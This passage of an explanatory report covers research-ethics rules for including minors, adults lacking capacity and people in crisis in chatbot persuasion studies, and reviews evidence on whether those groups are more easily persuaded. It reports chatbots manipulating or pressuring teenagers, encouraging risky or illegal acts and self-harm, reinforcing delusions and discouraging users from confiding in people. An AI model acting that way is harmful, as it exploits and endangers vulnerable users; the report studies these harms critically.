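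An adult who cannot consent can take part if a legally authorised representative consents for them. State or local law determines who can be a representative, and where no law covers the question, the institution can follow its own policy for consent outside research. However, under the HHS advisory committee's guide, a representative's decision does not count towards the behavioural exemption. The University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3)* goes further and bars researchers who use the exemption from deliberately including adults with decisional impairment.

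These restrictions concern decision-making ability, which a diagnosis alone does not determine. According to the committee's guide, the ability a participant needs depends on how complicated the task is. A man with early Alzheimer's disease may be unable to manage his investments but able to decide whether to spend ten minutes discussing bus fares. Under the federal exemption, his own agreement is enough for him to take part.

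#### England

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult has capacity. For people who lack it, section 30 makes "intrusive" research unlawful unless an appropriate body, usually a research ethics committee, has approved the project and the researchers follow the Act's other conditions. Research is intrusive if it would be unlawful to do it without consent to someone who had capacity. A chat about bus fares may not meet that definition, since people can lawfully argue with strangers without their consent. A study that also collects medical details is more likely to meet it, and a cautious researcher would assume that the Act applies.

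Under the main tests in section 31, the research must be connected with a condition that impairs the person's mind or brain, or with its treatment. There must also be reasonable grounds for believing that a study confined to people with capacity could not be comparably effective.

A general study of attitudes to bus fares fails both tests for a woman with advanced dementia, because it has nothing to do with her illness and other people could answer the question just as well. A study of whether dementia makes people easier for a chatbot to persuade passes the first test. To pass the second, the researchers would have to explain why studying only people with early dementia who can still consent would not be enough. They could argue that susceptibility may change once someone loses capacity, so results from the early stages can't answer the question.

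The research must also meet one of two conditions. Either it must have the potential to benefit the person without imposing a disproportionate burden, or it must aim to provide knowledge about what causes her condition or a similar one, how to treat it, or how to care for people who have it. Learning how to protect people with dementia from manipulative chatbots could count as knowledge about care. If the study relies on the second condition alone, the risk to her must be negligible, and the researchers may not significantly interfere with her freedom or privacy or do anything unduly invasive or restrictive. These limits would rule out trying to persuade her that her daughter is stealing from her, but might allow a friendly argument about gardening.

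Under section 32, the researchers must look for someone who cares for her or is interested in her welfare, other than as a paid or professional carer, and who is willing to advise them. If they find no one, they must nominate someone unconnected with the project. They ask this person, known as a consultee, whether she should take part and what she would probably have wanted. If the consultee advises that she would have declined, she can't take part. The researchers must give the consultee information about the project, so they would have to explain the chatbot's purpose, much as they would to a child's parent.

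Under section 33 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, researchers studying a person who lacks capacity to consent must stop anything she appears to object to, unless it is meant to protect her from harm or to relieve pain or discomfort. They must withdraw her without delay if she shows in any way that she wants to leave, and must assume that her interests outweigh those of science and society. In an online study, an upset participant may stop typing, so someone would probably have to sit with her to notice.

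Section 34 covers people who agreed to join a project that began before these rules took effect and who later lost capacity, so it does not apply to a new chatbot study.

The Act sets a stricter test for including adults without capacity than the US regulation does. A US review board must consider whether a study selects participants fairly given its purpose, but no federal provision requires research on these adults to concern their own condition.

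### People in crisis and isolated people

The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) lists extra HHS subparts, none of which covers people in a mental-health crisis. A review board can treat someone in crisis as having impaired decision-making capacity, but many distressed people understand a consent form. Whether a study excludes them depends on how the board and the researchers judge the risk.

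The definition of minimal risk gives review boards little help. It compares a study's risks with those of daily life but doesn't specify whose daily life. The subpart on prisoners has its own definition, which refers to the routine examination of healthy persons. A man who thinks about suicide every day already faces a high risk, but calling a distressing conversation acceptable for him on that basis would be perverse. A sensible board would use an ordinary person's daily life as the standard, then consider how much worse the conversation could be for him.

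The behavioural exemption may also discourage researchers from finding out who is in crisis, because it is simpler not to ask. If a study of political opinions doesn't ask about mental health, it collects nothing very sensitive, and the researchers have little reason to expect harm. If they add a question about suicidal thoughts, a leaked answer could damage someone's reputation or job prospects, so they must make the data hard to trace or have a board check the privacy arrangements. They also need a plan for responding when someone answers yes, at any hour.

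The rules cover isolated people even less. Isolation is not on the regulation's list of vulnerabilities, and it doesn't prevent an adult from consenting. No provision requires researchers to exclude lonely adults from a 15-minute chat, but a board could decide that loneliness leaves them open to undue influence, particularly in a study of companion chatbots, and ask for extra safeguards.

### The Declaration of Helsinki

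The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable individuals, groups and communities against the harms of including them (paragraph 19), because when such people have distinctive health needs, excluding them can prolong or worsen the disparities they already face. Researchers should also give the vulnerable people they include specific support and protection.

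Paragraph 20 limits this for people in situations of particular vulnerability. Research on them is justified only if it responds to their health needs and priorities and they stand to benefit from the resulting knowledge, practices or interventions. Researchers should include them only when the research cannot be done with a less vulnerable group, or when leaving them out would perpetuate or worsen their disparities. The 2013 version had only the first of these two grounds.

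Under these paragraphs, there is a good case for studying whether a chatbot can talk people with depression out of taking their medication, because the study concerns their health and results from people without depression might not apply to them. There is no such reason to recruit people with depression for a study of whether a chatbot can change views on bus fares, and such a study is not medical research. The Declaration is a professional code and has legal force only where a law or contract adopts it.

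### Universities, companies and the reach of the rules

The Common Rule covers research that a participating US federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. The children's subpart is narrower and covers research that HHS conducts or supports. Chen and colleagues paid for their experiments with a grant from Open Philanthropy, a private funder. Unless some other federal connection brought the research under the rules, Yale's own policy would have been the reason for the review.

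Universities commonly extend the rules to research that the federal government doesn't fund. UConn Health's *Institutional Review Board (IRB)* (2018) generally uses the federal exemption categories regardless of who funds the research. AAHRPP's *Use of the Evaluation Instrument for Accreditation* requires organisations that want accreditation to apply their research protections to all research, regardless of funding. The medical writer Gary Evans explains that, under an older system, universities could tick a box to promise the government that they would apply the rules to all their research. One of his interviewees observed that universities that left the box blank came to do the same.

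A university can also set its own rules for research that the federal rules do not cover. The University of Nevada, Reno's *566. Exempt Review and Approval* allows exempt review under the university's own "IRB-Flexibility" policy as well as under the federal categories. It still requires the university to approve or acknowledge all human research that involves its staff. When a researcher is told that "the IRB won't allow it", the reason may therefore be a local policy that the university could change.

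Companies have more freedom, although the Common Rule applies to AI companies that take federal research money. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for research on the medical products it regulates, which could include a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression. A company that works with university researchers may also have to follow the university's policy. If none of these rules apply, the company can pay adults to argue with its model without Common Rule review, though state and foreign laws may impose limits. The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues had an internal ethics board, but a company can set up such a board voluntarily.

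Routine product testing may fall outside the Common Rule, even when a company has federal funding for other work, because the rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that compares two versions of a companion chatbot to see which keeps users talking longer can argue that it only wants to improve its product. Its users may include the lonely and distressed people whom an academic researcher would need months of planning to recruit. England's Mental Capacity Act applies regardless of who funds the research, so a company needs approval, as a university does, to carry out intrusive research on people without capacity.

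### Required exclusions and chosen ones

Where the children's subpart of the US research regulations applies, researchers can't enrol a 15-year-old without parental permission unless a review board waives it. They also need the HHS Secretary's approval to expose healthy children to more than minimal risk without a prospect of direct benefit. In England, the Mental Capacity Act prohibits intrusive research on adults who lack capacity if the research is unrelated to their condition.

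Most of the other gaps result from researchers' choices. US researchers could study 15-year-olds' views on tuition fees with a parent's permission. They could recruit people with mild dementia who are able to consent, and ask a review board to approve a carefully supervised study of people who have recently been in crisis. They could already include isolated adults under the same exemption that covers other participants.

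Cost and speed explain much of the reluctance to recruit these groups. Chen and colleagues recruited 5,267 adults for their second experiment in two days, and they estimate that a conversation through Prolific costs about $2.39, including payment, fees and computing. A team that wanted as many 15-year-olds would have to find schools or families, send out consent forms and wait for replies. If three in ten families agreed, the team would have to approach about 17,600 families.

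## Are children and teenagers more easily persuaded by AI than adults?

Many children trust chatbots and some treat them as friends, but it is unclear whether chatbots persuade children more easily than they persuade adults. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, ratings of chatbot conversations that children read, and chatbots that children built themselves. None of the studies described here compared minors who talked with a chatbot arguing for a position to a control group, so they provide no estimate for under-18s to set against the 13.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for adults. The studies measure exposure and trust, either of which could make persuasion easier.

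### How much children use chatbots

Young people in the UK are adopting chatbots faster than adults, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) by the communications regulator Ofcom. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports that 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the adult figure as 64% and reports that 35% of the children who used chatbots did so every day. Just over a third of those aged 13 to 17 had role-played with a chatbot, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026).

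Among the child users, 53% used chatbots for schoolwork and 9% used them for company or someone to talk to. That 9% is about 7% of all the online children. In a separate survey by Ofcom, about 12% of adult AI users said they used it for conversation. The questions were worded differently, but there is no sign in these figures that it is mainly children who seek company from chatbots.

Researchers at Florida Atlantic University and the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire surveyed 3,466 American teenagers aged 13 to 17. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* describes the sample as nationally representative. About 60% had used a chatbot, and 60.1% of those users gave friendship as a reason, more than six times Ofcom's figure for company. The American sample was older, but age is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The two surveys probably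 used different definitions of a chatbot, friendship or both.

Records of what young people actually type are closer to the British result. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* analysed keystrokes and found that requests for help with emotional or behavioural problems were fairly rare. However, the sample was not representative, and the researchers suggest that some young people may cope with distress through role-play without asking for help.

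Children who already have difficulties are more likely to use AI for company. The online-safety charity Internet Matters surveyed 1,000 UK children aged 9 to 17 in April and May 2025. Its report, *Me, myself and AI* (2025), counts children as vulnerable if they have a formal education, health and care plan, receive support for special educational needs, or need professional help for a physical or mental health condition.

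| Among children who use chatbots | All | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Say it feels like talking to a friend | 35% | 50% |
| Use chatbots because they have no one else to talk to | 12% | 23% |
| Have no concerns about following a chatbot's advice | 40% | 50% |

The first column includes the vulnerable children, so the gap between vulnerable children and others is wider than it looks. But the definition of "vulnerable" covers both a child who gets extra help with reading and a child in psychiatric treatment, and the two may respond to a chatbot very differently.

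The figures on advice are the most relevant to persuasion, but it is easy to read too much into them because some of the children asked chatbots what to wear and others asked about their mental health. A girl who has no concerns about following advice on shoes might still ignore a chatbot that told her to stop seeing her counsellor.

### Friendly and plain-spoken chatbots

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested whether a chatbot's manner affects how much children trust it. They recruited American parents through CloudResearch Connect and had them pass a separate link to their child, for a final sample of 284 parent-child pairs. The children were 11 to 15 years old, averaging 13, and 94% had used a chatbot. Parents reported that a third of the children had a mental health diagnosis.

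Each child and each parent read two conversations, in random order, about a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project. In the "relational" version, the chatbot spoke like a friend, saying that it cared, was proud of the student and would always be there to listen. In the "transparent" version, it was kind but impersonal and mentioned that AI does not experience feelings. Both conversations were about 175 words long, and in both the chatbot encouraged the student to speak to the group again.

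The children then rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Children's average rating | Relational | Transparent | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | Yes |
| Likeability | 4.39 | 3.78 | Yes |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | Yes |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | Yes |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | No |

Friendly wording affected emotional closeness most. Its effect on trust was less than half as large, and the children trusted even the plain-spoken chatbot fairly well.

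Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found the two chatbots similarly helpful, but the reported averages cast doubt on this. The gap in helpfulness was larger than the gap in trust. Given how widely the ratings varied, the helpfulness gap would have been significant in a simple comparison of each child's two scores. The researchers' model also adjusted for background characteristics, which probably explains why their result was different. The helpfulness gap matters because children who thought the friendly chatbot more useful may have trusted it partly for that reason, not only because it sounded as though it cared.

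#### Which children preferred the friendly chatbot

After reading both conversations, 66.8% of the children preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8% preferred the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. Among parents, 53.4% preferred the relational chatbot, 28.8% preferred the transparent one and 17.8% liked both equally. These percentages exclude people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, including 31 of the children.

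The study doesn't show that friendly chatbots appeal less to adults, because the researchers wanted to know which style parents preferred for their child, and many parents answered with safety in mind. It also doesn't show whether children trust a friendly chatbot more than adults do. The parents rated both chatbots for trust and closeness, but the paper analyses only the children's ratings.

Children who preferred the relational chatbot had somewhat more stress, anxiety and trouble in their relationships. The questionnaires were scaled so that the average young person scores 50 and most score between 40 and 60. On family relationships, where higher is better, these children averaged 46.6, compared with 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent chatbot. They also had higher scores for stress (55.8 against 51.6) and anxiety (51.3 against 44.9), and poorer relationships with other children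 than those who liked both chatbots equally. Differences in social isolation were too small to be conclusive, and parent-reported depressive symptoms did not differ significantly.

Kim and colleagues describe the children who preferred the relational style as socially and emotionally vulnerable, which is a strong term for a group whose anxiety was almost exactly average. The 35 or so children who preferred the transparent chatbot were more unusual, because they were calmer than most. The study measured everything at one time, so it can't show whether stress draws children to friendly chatbots, whether such chatbots add to their stress, or whether something else explains both.

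#### Why this is not evidence of persuasion

The children in this study read somebody else's conversation. No chatbot tried to change their minds, and the researchers did not measure their opinions before and after. A child might give a chatbot 5 out of 5 for trust and still think that speaking to the group is a bad idea.

Researchers could use the materials in a persuasion experiment. One group would talk to a friendly chatbot and another to an impersonal one, with both chatbots arguing for the same position, such as a later start to the school day. A third group would chat about something else. If the friendly chatbot changed children's views more than the impersonal one, its manner would have made it more persuasive. Testing their parents too would show whether the difference was larger for children. The friendly chatbot might not be more persuasive, since Chen and colleagues found that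 a chatbot posing as a teacher did no better with adults than an openly artificial one.

### Teenagers who felt manipulated

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin also asked the 3,466 American teenagers in their survey about bad experiences with chatbots. They found that 23.1% had felt manipulated or pressured by a chatbot, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*. A chatbot had encouraged 18.7% to do something unethical or illegal and 15.2% to do something risky, and 14.7% had received messages about self-harm. In all, 47.1% reported at least one of 13 such experiences, but summaries of the study differ on whether that is a share of all the teenagers or only of those who had used a chatbot.

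Thirteen-year-olds reported more of these experiences than older teenagers. Hinduja's explanation is that adolescents may be more likely to trust a chatbot and act on what it says because they are still developing critical thinking and a sense of identity. That may be true, but the survey didn't test it. Teenagers reported what chatbots had said to them and how it felt, and the published results don't show how many changed their minds or followed the chatbot's suggestions.

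Feeling manipulated is also a poor measure of susceptibility. A teenager who notices a chatbot pressuring her may be in a good position to resist it, and successful manipulation often goes unnoticed. If 13-year-olds were simply worse at spotting manipulation, they would report less of it.

The age difference may have other explanations. Younger teenagers may use different apps or push chatbots harder to see what they will say. Some may also have given joke answers, a familiar problem in anonymous surveys of teenagers that can greatly inflate the figures for rare experiences. Boys and heterosexual teenagers also reported more harm, and the researchers called the latter result counterintuitive because earlier studies had found greater online risks for LGBTQ+ youth. The survey did not include adults, many of whom might also say that a chatbot had pressured them, so it is unclear whether 23.1%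 is high.

### Trust among older teenagers

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, found little sign among students in Shanghai that troubled teenagers trust chatbots most. Such a pattern might be expected if troubled teenagers are the easiest to influence. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 213 students at three schools and analysed 152 responses, after removing students who had never used a chatbot or who failed attention checks. The average age was almost 16.

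Students who said they cope well with setbacks trusted chatbots slightly more. The correlation was 0.18, so differences in this resilience accounted for about 3% of the differences in trust. Social anxiety had no overall relationship with trust, but among students older than about 16 and a half, the more anxious ones trusted chatbots less. Knowledge of AI made no significant difference. This result doesn't support the hope that lessons about AI will make teenagers more cautious, but students rated their own knowledge, and the researchers think many overrated it.

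These results are in some tension with those of Kim and colleagues, but the two studies asked about different things. The American children judged a chatbot that was comforting someone, while the Shanghai students mostly used chatbots for schoolwork. In interviews with 15 of the Shanghai students, the researchers did not find the strong emotional trust that news reports have described. One interviewee objected to the suggestion that a chatbot "tries its best" because it made the software sound human.

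Trusting a chatbot as a tool can still leave someone open to influence. One student said that if she chose B on a question she was unsure about and the chatbot gave D, she would definitely believe the chatbot. Fourteen of the 15 students had received unsatisfactory answers, including invented references, but most rarely gave up on a chatbot because of them. A chatbot with a hidden purpose might influence such students more easily through a false fact in a history essay than through an offer of friendship.

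The study shows that vulnerability and trust don't always go together, but it has no adult comparison group, so it can't show whether teenagers trust chatbots more than their parents do. Its students also came from schools in one wealthy city where the researchers had contacts.

### What children think makes a chatbot trustworthy

Younger children may put more weight on how certain a chatbot sounds. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops in which 115 learners aged roughly 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. They wrote rules for the chatbots and set four characteristics to low, medium or high, which the researchers scored from 1 to 3. These characteristics included confidence, or how definitely the chatbot stated its answers, and transparency, or how openly it explained its limits.

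| Average setting | Primary school | Ages 10–13 | Ages 14–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 2.68 | 2.62 | 2.29 |
| Transparency | 2.18 | 2.28 | 2.59 |

The two younger groups made their chatbots sound more certain, while the oldest group made theirs more open about their limits. If children also prefer certainty in chatbots made by other people, a model that states falsehoods confidently could be especially persuasive to a 9-year-old. But the children were choosing how their own chatbots should talk, which doesn't show that a confident chatbot would persuade them.

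The 10- to 13-year-olds built 34 hobby chatbots, of which five were designed to give incorrect answers and five talked nonsense. One student who had built two chatbots called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do, although one was designed to give wrong answers. This could be a sign of confusion, but it could equally mean the student understood that a chatbot serves the purposes of whoever built it.

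The age comparison is weak. The oldest group had only 15 learners, who attended weekly online sessions, while the 10- to 13-year-olds came to a two-day camp and the youngest children had three weeks of daily lessons. These differences in teaching could have produced the differences in settings, and Ozturk and colleagues present the comparison as exploratory.

### Comparisons between children and adults

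The best-known experiment comparing children with adults used robots and predates modern chatbots. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer et al., 2018) used a test that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. Participants say which of several lines matches another in length after hearing the rest of the group answer, sometimes with an obviously wrong choice. Adults tended to go along with a group of people but not with a group of small humanoid robots. Children aged 7 to 9 were more likely to follow the robots. They got 87% of the answers right when alone and 75% when robots were present, and about three-quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots'.

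This is evidence that machines can sway young children in a situation where adults hold firm. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because the robots gave no reasons. A child who repeats a wrong answer may know it is wrong but not want to be the odd one out. A chatbot on a phone also lacks the social pressure of several robots around a table. Results from 7-year-olds are also a poor guide to how 16-year-olds would respond.

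Other research suggests that people may not become steadily harder to influence as they grow up. In their review of earlier studies, Ozturk and colleagues cite one finding that older children are less inclined than younger ones to treat machines as human but more inclined to trust the information machines provide. They also cite a finding that school-age children are more sceptical of inaccurate robots than adults are, and that this scepticism increases with age. A friendly manner might therefore work best on young children, and a confident list of facts on older ones. Children might also lose trust in a chatbot sooner than adults after catching it making mistakes.

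### Reasons to expect larger or smaller effects

There is a fairly good case that AI persuades children of primary-school age more easily than adults. They went along with robots that adults ignored, and they seem to associate certainty with trustworthiness. They also know less about most subjects, so they have fewer facts to use against a misleading argument. A 9-year-old who has never heard of farm subsidies can't easily tell whether a chatbot has left out the main objection to them, and she may not think to check. An earlier Ofcom report found that few children questioned the accuracy of what AI produced, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

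The evidence is much more mixed for older teenagers. The Shanghai students relied on chatbots for facts but were wary of confiding in them, and the 14- to 18-year-olds in the chatbot workshops valued chatbots being open about their limits. Many adults know little about farm subsidies too, so a 17-year-old who has studied the subject at school may be harder to mislead than her parents.

The topic could matter more than age. In the Google DeepMind study of adults, the same model was far more effective than information cards on investments, but only slightly more effective, or less effective, on health supplements. Teenagers probably have weak opinions about pensions and strong ones about whether schools should ban phones. A chatbot might therefore change their views more than adults' views on pensions, but less on phone bans. If so, an experiment on only one of these topics would be misleading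 about teenagers in general.

Researchers would also need to report results for narrow age bands. If a chatbot shifted 10-year-olds' views by 12 points and 16-year-olds' views by 4, a study with equal numbers of each would report an average effect of 8 points on "children", which would be too low for the younger group and too high for the older one. With parental permission, researchers could give both age groups and their parents the same conversations on several topics and compare each group with its own control group.

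## Are people in crisis, isolated people and people with cognitive impairment more easily persuaded?

None of the studies described here shows that AI persuades people in crisis, isolated people or people with cognitive impairment more easily than it persuades others. People in crisis and people with cognitive impairment are plausibly more susceptible. Whether isolated people are is unknown, and the one relevant comparison, which was small, found no difference. Most researchers have measured heavy use, attachment or harm in these groups, but have not tested whether the same chatbot persuades them more than it persuades other adults.

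### People in a mental-health crisis

Online panels include adults who have recently had suicidal thoughts, and researchers can find them by asking. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults through Prolific. All had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. Each had also had suicidal thoughts, harmed themselves, needed emergency or inpatient psychiatric care, or had symptoms of or treatment for a diagnosed condition. About half (51.5%) reported suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 21 had stayed in a psychiatric hospital.

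Of these people, 71.3% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both, so the results may not apply to people in crisis who get no professional help. The most common reason for turning to a chatbot, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. AI was the only support that 16.3% used, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts.

About three-quarters of participants (74.8%) found their chatbot conversations helpful or relieving often or very often, and 3.0% found them harmful or destabilising that often. Participants with suicidal thoughts reported much the same benefits as the others, but they relied more on the chatbot, felt more attached to it and had more destabilising experiences.

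They also reported more of what Varadarajan and colleagues call harm-facilitating behaviour, in which a chatbot encourages or normalises something harmful, discourages the person from talking to other people, or reinforces an ungrounded belief.

| Participants | Share who had met harm-facilitating behaviour |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 54.0% |
| No active suicidal thoughts in the past year | 44.1% |
| Active suicidal thoughts in the past year | 66.7% |
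| Psychiatric hospital stay in the past year (21 people) | 90.5% |

These figures describe what people remember chatbots doing, not how people responded. A woman who recalls a chatbot telling her not to bother her sister may have rung her sister anyway. Frequent users were no more likely to report such behaviour, so how often people used chatbots didn't explain the pattern. But someone who talks to a chatbot about self-harm gives it more chances to say something dangerous than someone who talks about a difficult boss. Depression can also make people remember a conversation more negatively.

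#### Do people in crisis follow a chatbot's advice?

The survey's closest measure of persuasion is its question about what people did after a conversation. Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of participants, and nearly all of them approved. Yet participants who had received this suggestion more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional. Suggestions to turn to a friend, relative or peer, however, were associated with contacting someone trusted (odds ratio 2.00).

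Chatbots' advice to see a professional did not work, which is fairly weak evidence against the idea that people in distress are easy to influence in general. Many participants already had a therapist, and chatbots may repeat the advice most often to the people who keep refusing it.

Susceptibility may depend on what the chatbot is arguing for. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. People without suicidal thoughts clearly preferred replies that offered crisis resources or brought in a human. People with two or more signs of high risk, such as a recent hospital stay, showed almost no such preference. A man in despair might therefore resist a chatbot that urges him to ring a helpline but readily accept one that tells him his family would be better off without him. An experiment on an unrelated topic,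 such as bus fares, would not detect either reaction.

#### Chatbots and delusions

Clinicians' most direct evidence that chatbots can harm people in crisis concerns psychosis. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports on a review of electronic health records at a large American medical centre. The researchers associated chatbots with worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental-health patients. Of these cases, 61% involved people in their first episode of psychosis.

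The 61% figure does not by itself show that first-episode patients are more at risk, because their risk also depends on how many of the patients who use chatbots are in a first episode. Suppose 1,000 patients with psychosis use chatbots and 100 of them get worse in connection with it, 61 of them in a first episode. If 610 of the 1,000 were in a first episode, the risk would be 10% for both groups. If only 200 were, the risk would be about 31% for first-episode patients (61 out of 200) and about 5% for the others (39 out of 800).

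Other explanations would remain even if the second hospital were the real one. People in a first episode are often young and may use chatbots more. Their doctors are also likely to ask in detail about the preceding weeks, while a psychiatrist who has treated someone for 20 years may never ask about chatbots.

The order of events is also hard to establish. Mania reduces the need for sleep, and a person awake at four in the morning with grand ideas may have only a chatbot to talk to. Long conversations could therefore be an early symptom of the episode, a cause of its worsening, or both.

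Conversation records show more clearly what the chatbots contribute. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Because the researchers studied people who had become delusional, they could not tell how many other users received the same flattery and ignored it.

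News reports and lawsuits have the same limitation. In CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, ChatGPT users say their delusions grew as they talked to it. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denies responsibility. Even if the allegations were proven, they would establish only what happened to one person.

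To turn cases into a rate, researchers need to know how many similar people used chatbots without coming to harm, because a hundred cases could come from 1,000 users or 10 million. To attribute the harm to chatbots, they also need to know how many similar people became just as ill without using one. Some people developed delusions about radio and television long before chatbots existed, and some of today's patients would have become ill anyway.

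Reinforcing a delusion also differs from the persuasion that most experiments measure. In those experiments, the chatbot tries to move the participant towards a position chosen in advance. With a delusion, the user often supplies the idea and the chatbot agrees. The nearest equivalent among the large experiments is the Google DeepMind team's count of people who strengthened a view they already held. An agreeable chatbot could be dangerous to someone with psychosis even if that person would firmly resist attempts to change their mind. Some people with psychosis may also be hard to persuade because they suspect the chatbot of working against them.

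#### How many users are in crisis?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups can overlap. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the first two figures as about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

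OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can alter these estimates considerably, as they can in tests for rare diseases. Suppose that 1,000 of every million users are in crisis. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users would flag 800 + 999 = 1,799 people, or 0.18% of users. More than half of those flagged would not be in crisis, and the detector would miss 200 people who were. No detector can count people who are planning suicide but show no sign of it in their conversations with ChatGPT.

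The estimates show that many people in crisis talk to chatbots, but they don't measure how the conversations affect them. They also suggest that a general sample would include too few of these people to reveal much about them. If the 10,101 participants in the Google DeepMind study resembled ChatGPT's users, about 15 of them would have shown signs of suicidal planning in any one week.

The chatbots have also been changing. OpenAI estimates that an update to its model cut replies that fell short of its own standards by 65% to 80% across sensitive topics. Varadarajan and colleagues asked survey participants about the previous 12 months and didn't separate one model from another, so some of the harm they recorded may have come from models that companies have since replaced.

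#### Influence that helps

Chatbots may also change the thinking of people in crisis for the better. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* In one, a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3% (about 30 people) reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The reviewers had serious concerns about bias in that survey, which had no comparison group. Individual accounts of chatbots preventing or causing suicide don't show how often either happens.

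Better evidence of benefit comes from a small randomised trial, in which a chatbot designed for suicidal patients in emergency departments improved the delivery of recommended care. In another study, none of 29 commercial chatbots responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. Elbarbary and colleagues conclude that clinical design matters more than the underlying technology.

People in crisis are plausibly easier to persuade. They report more harmful chatbot behaviour, chatbots can worsen some people's delusions, and a person in acute distress may find it hard to weigh an argument. But the survey did not measure beliefs before and after a conversation, and the clinical cases have no controls. A severely depressed person may also be too withdrawn or hopeless to be persuaded by a chatbot.

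### Isolated people

A person is isolated if they have little contact with others and lonely if they feel that they lack it, and many people are only one of the two. Four studies of chatbots and social life cover both isolation and loneliness to some extent, and two are randomised trials. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports a trial of Replika.

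The other two are a Stanford-led team's surveys of people who use Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters. The team published its first results in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and a follow-up in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

| | ChatGPT trial | Replika trial | First Character.AI survey | Character.AI follow-up |
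|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 981 | 155 of 183 | 1,131 | 439 of 1,182 |
| Length | 28 days | 21 days | One survey | Two surveys about a year apart |
| Assigned at random | Text or voice, and type of topic | Chatbot or word games | Nothing | Nothing |
| Main result | Heavier users ended up lonelier | No overall effect on loneliness | Users seeking companionship had lower well-being | Sustained use went with lower well-being |

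None of these chatbots had instructions to change anyone's mind about a particular issue. The results are mainly about whether chatbots affect people's social lives, not whether lonely people are easier to persuade.

#### Does loneliness cause heavy use, or heavy use loneliness?

Participants in the ChatGPT trial had to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, but their actual averages ranged from 1 to nearly 28 minutes. Those who talked for longer ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. This does not show that the chatbot made them lonely, because participants decided for themselves how long to talk. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned only the mode (text or one of two voices) and the type of topic (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

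Lonely people have a reason to talk for longer. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but this only partly solves the problem. If a woman's marriage ends in the second week, she may become lonelier and also start talking to ChatGPT every evening. She gave her first-day answers before the breakup, so adjusting for them can't remove its effect. Chatbot use and loneliness could also reinforce each other, as when a lonely man chats instead of going out and becomes lonelier as a result.

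On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month. Because everyone used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues can't tell whether the chatbot, the holidays or the change of season helped. The 981 participants don't include people the researchers dropped for missing tasks or surveys, some of whom may have stopped answering messages during a very bad fortnight.

Guingrich and Graziano tested causation better by including a control group that didn't use a chatbot. They asked participants either to talk to Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group had a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks, but not after three.

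The Replika trial also counts against the fear that companion chatbots quickly become a habit. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey had kept using the chatbot, while 62% of the other group had kept playing the word games. But researchers paid ordinary panel members to try Replika, and people who seek out a companion chatbot may be much more likely to keep using it.

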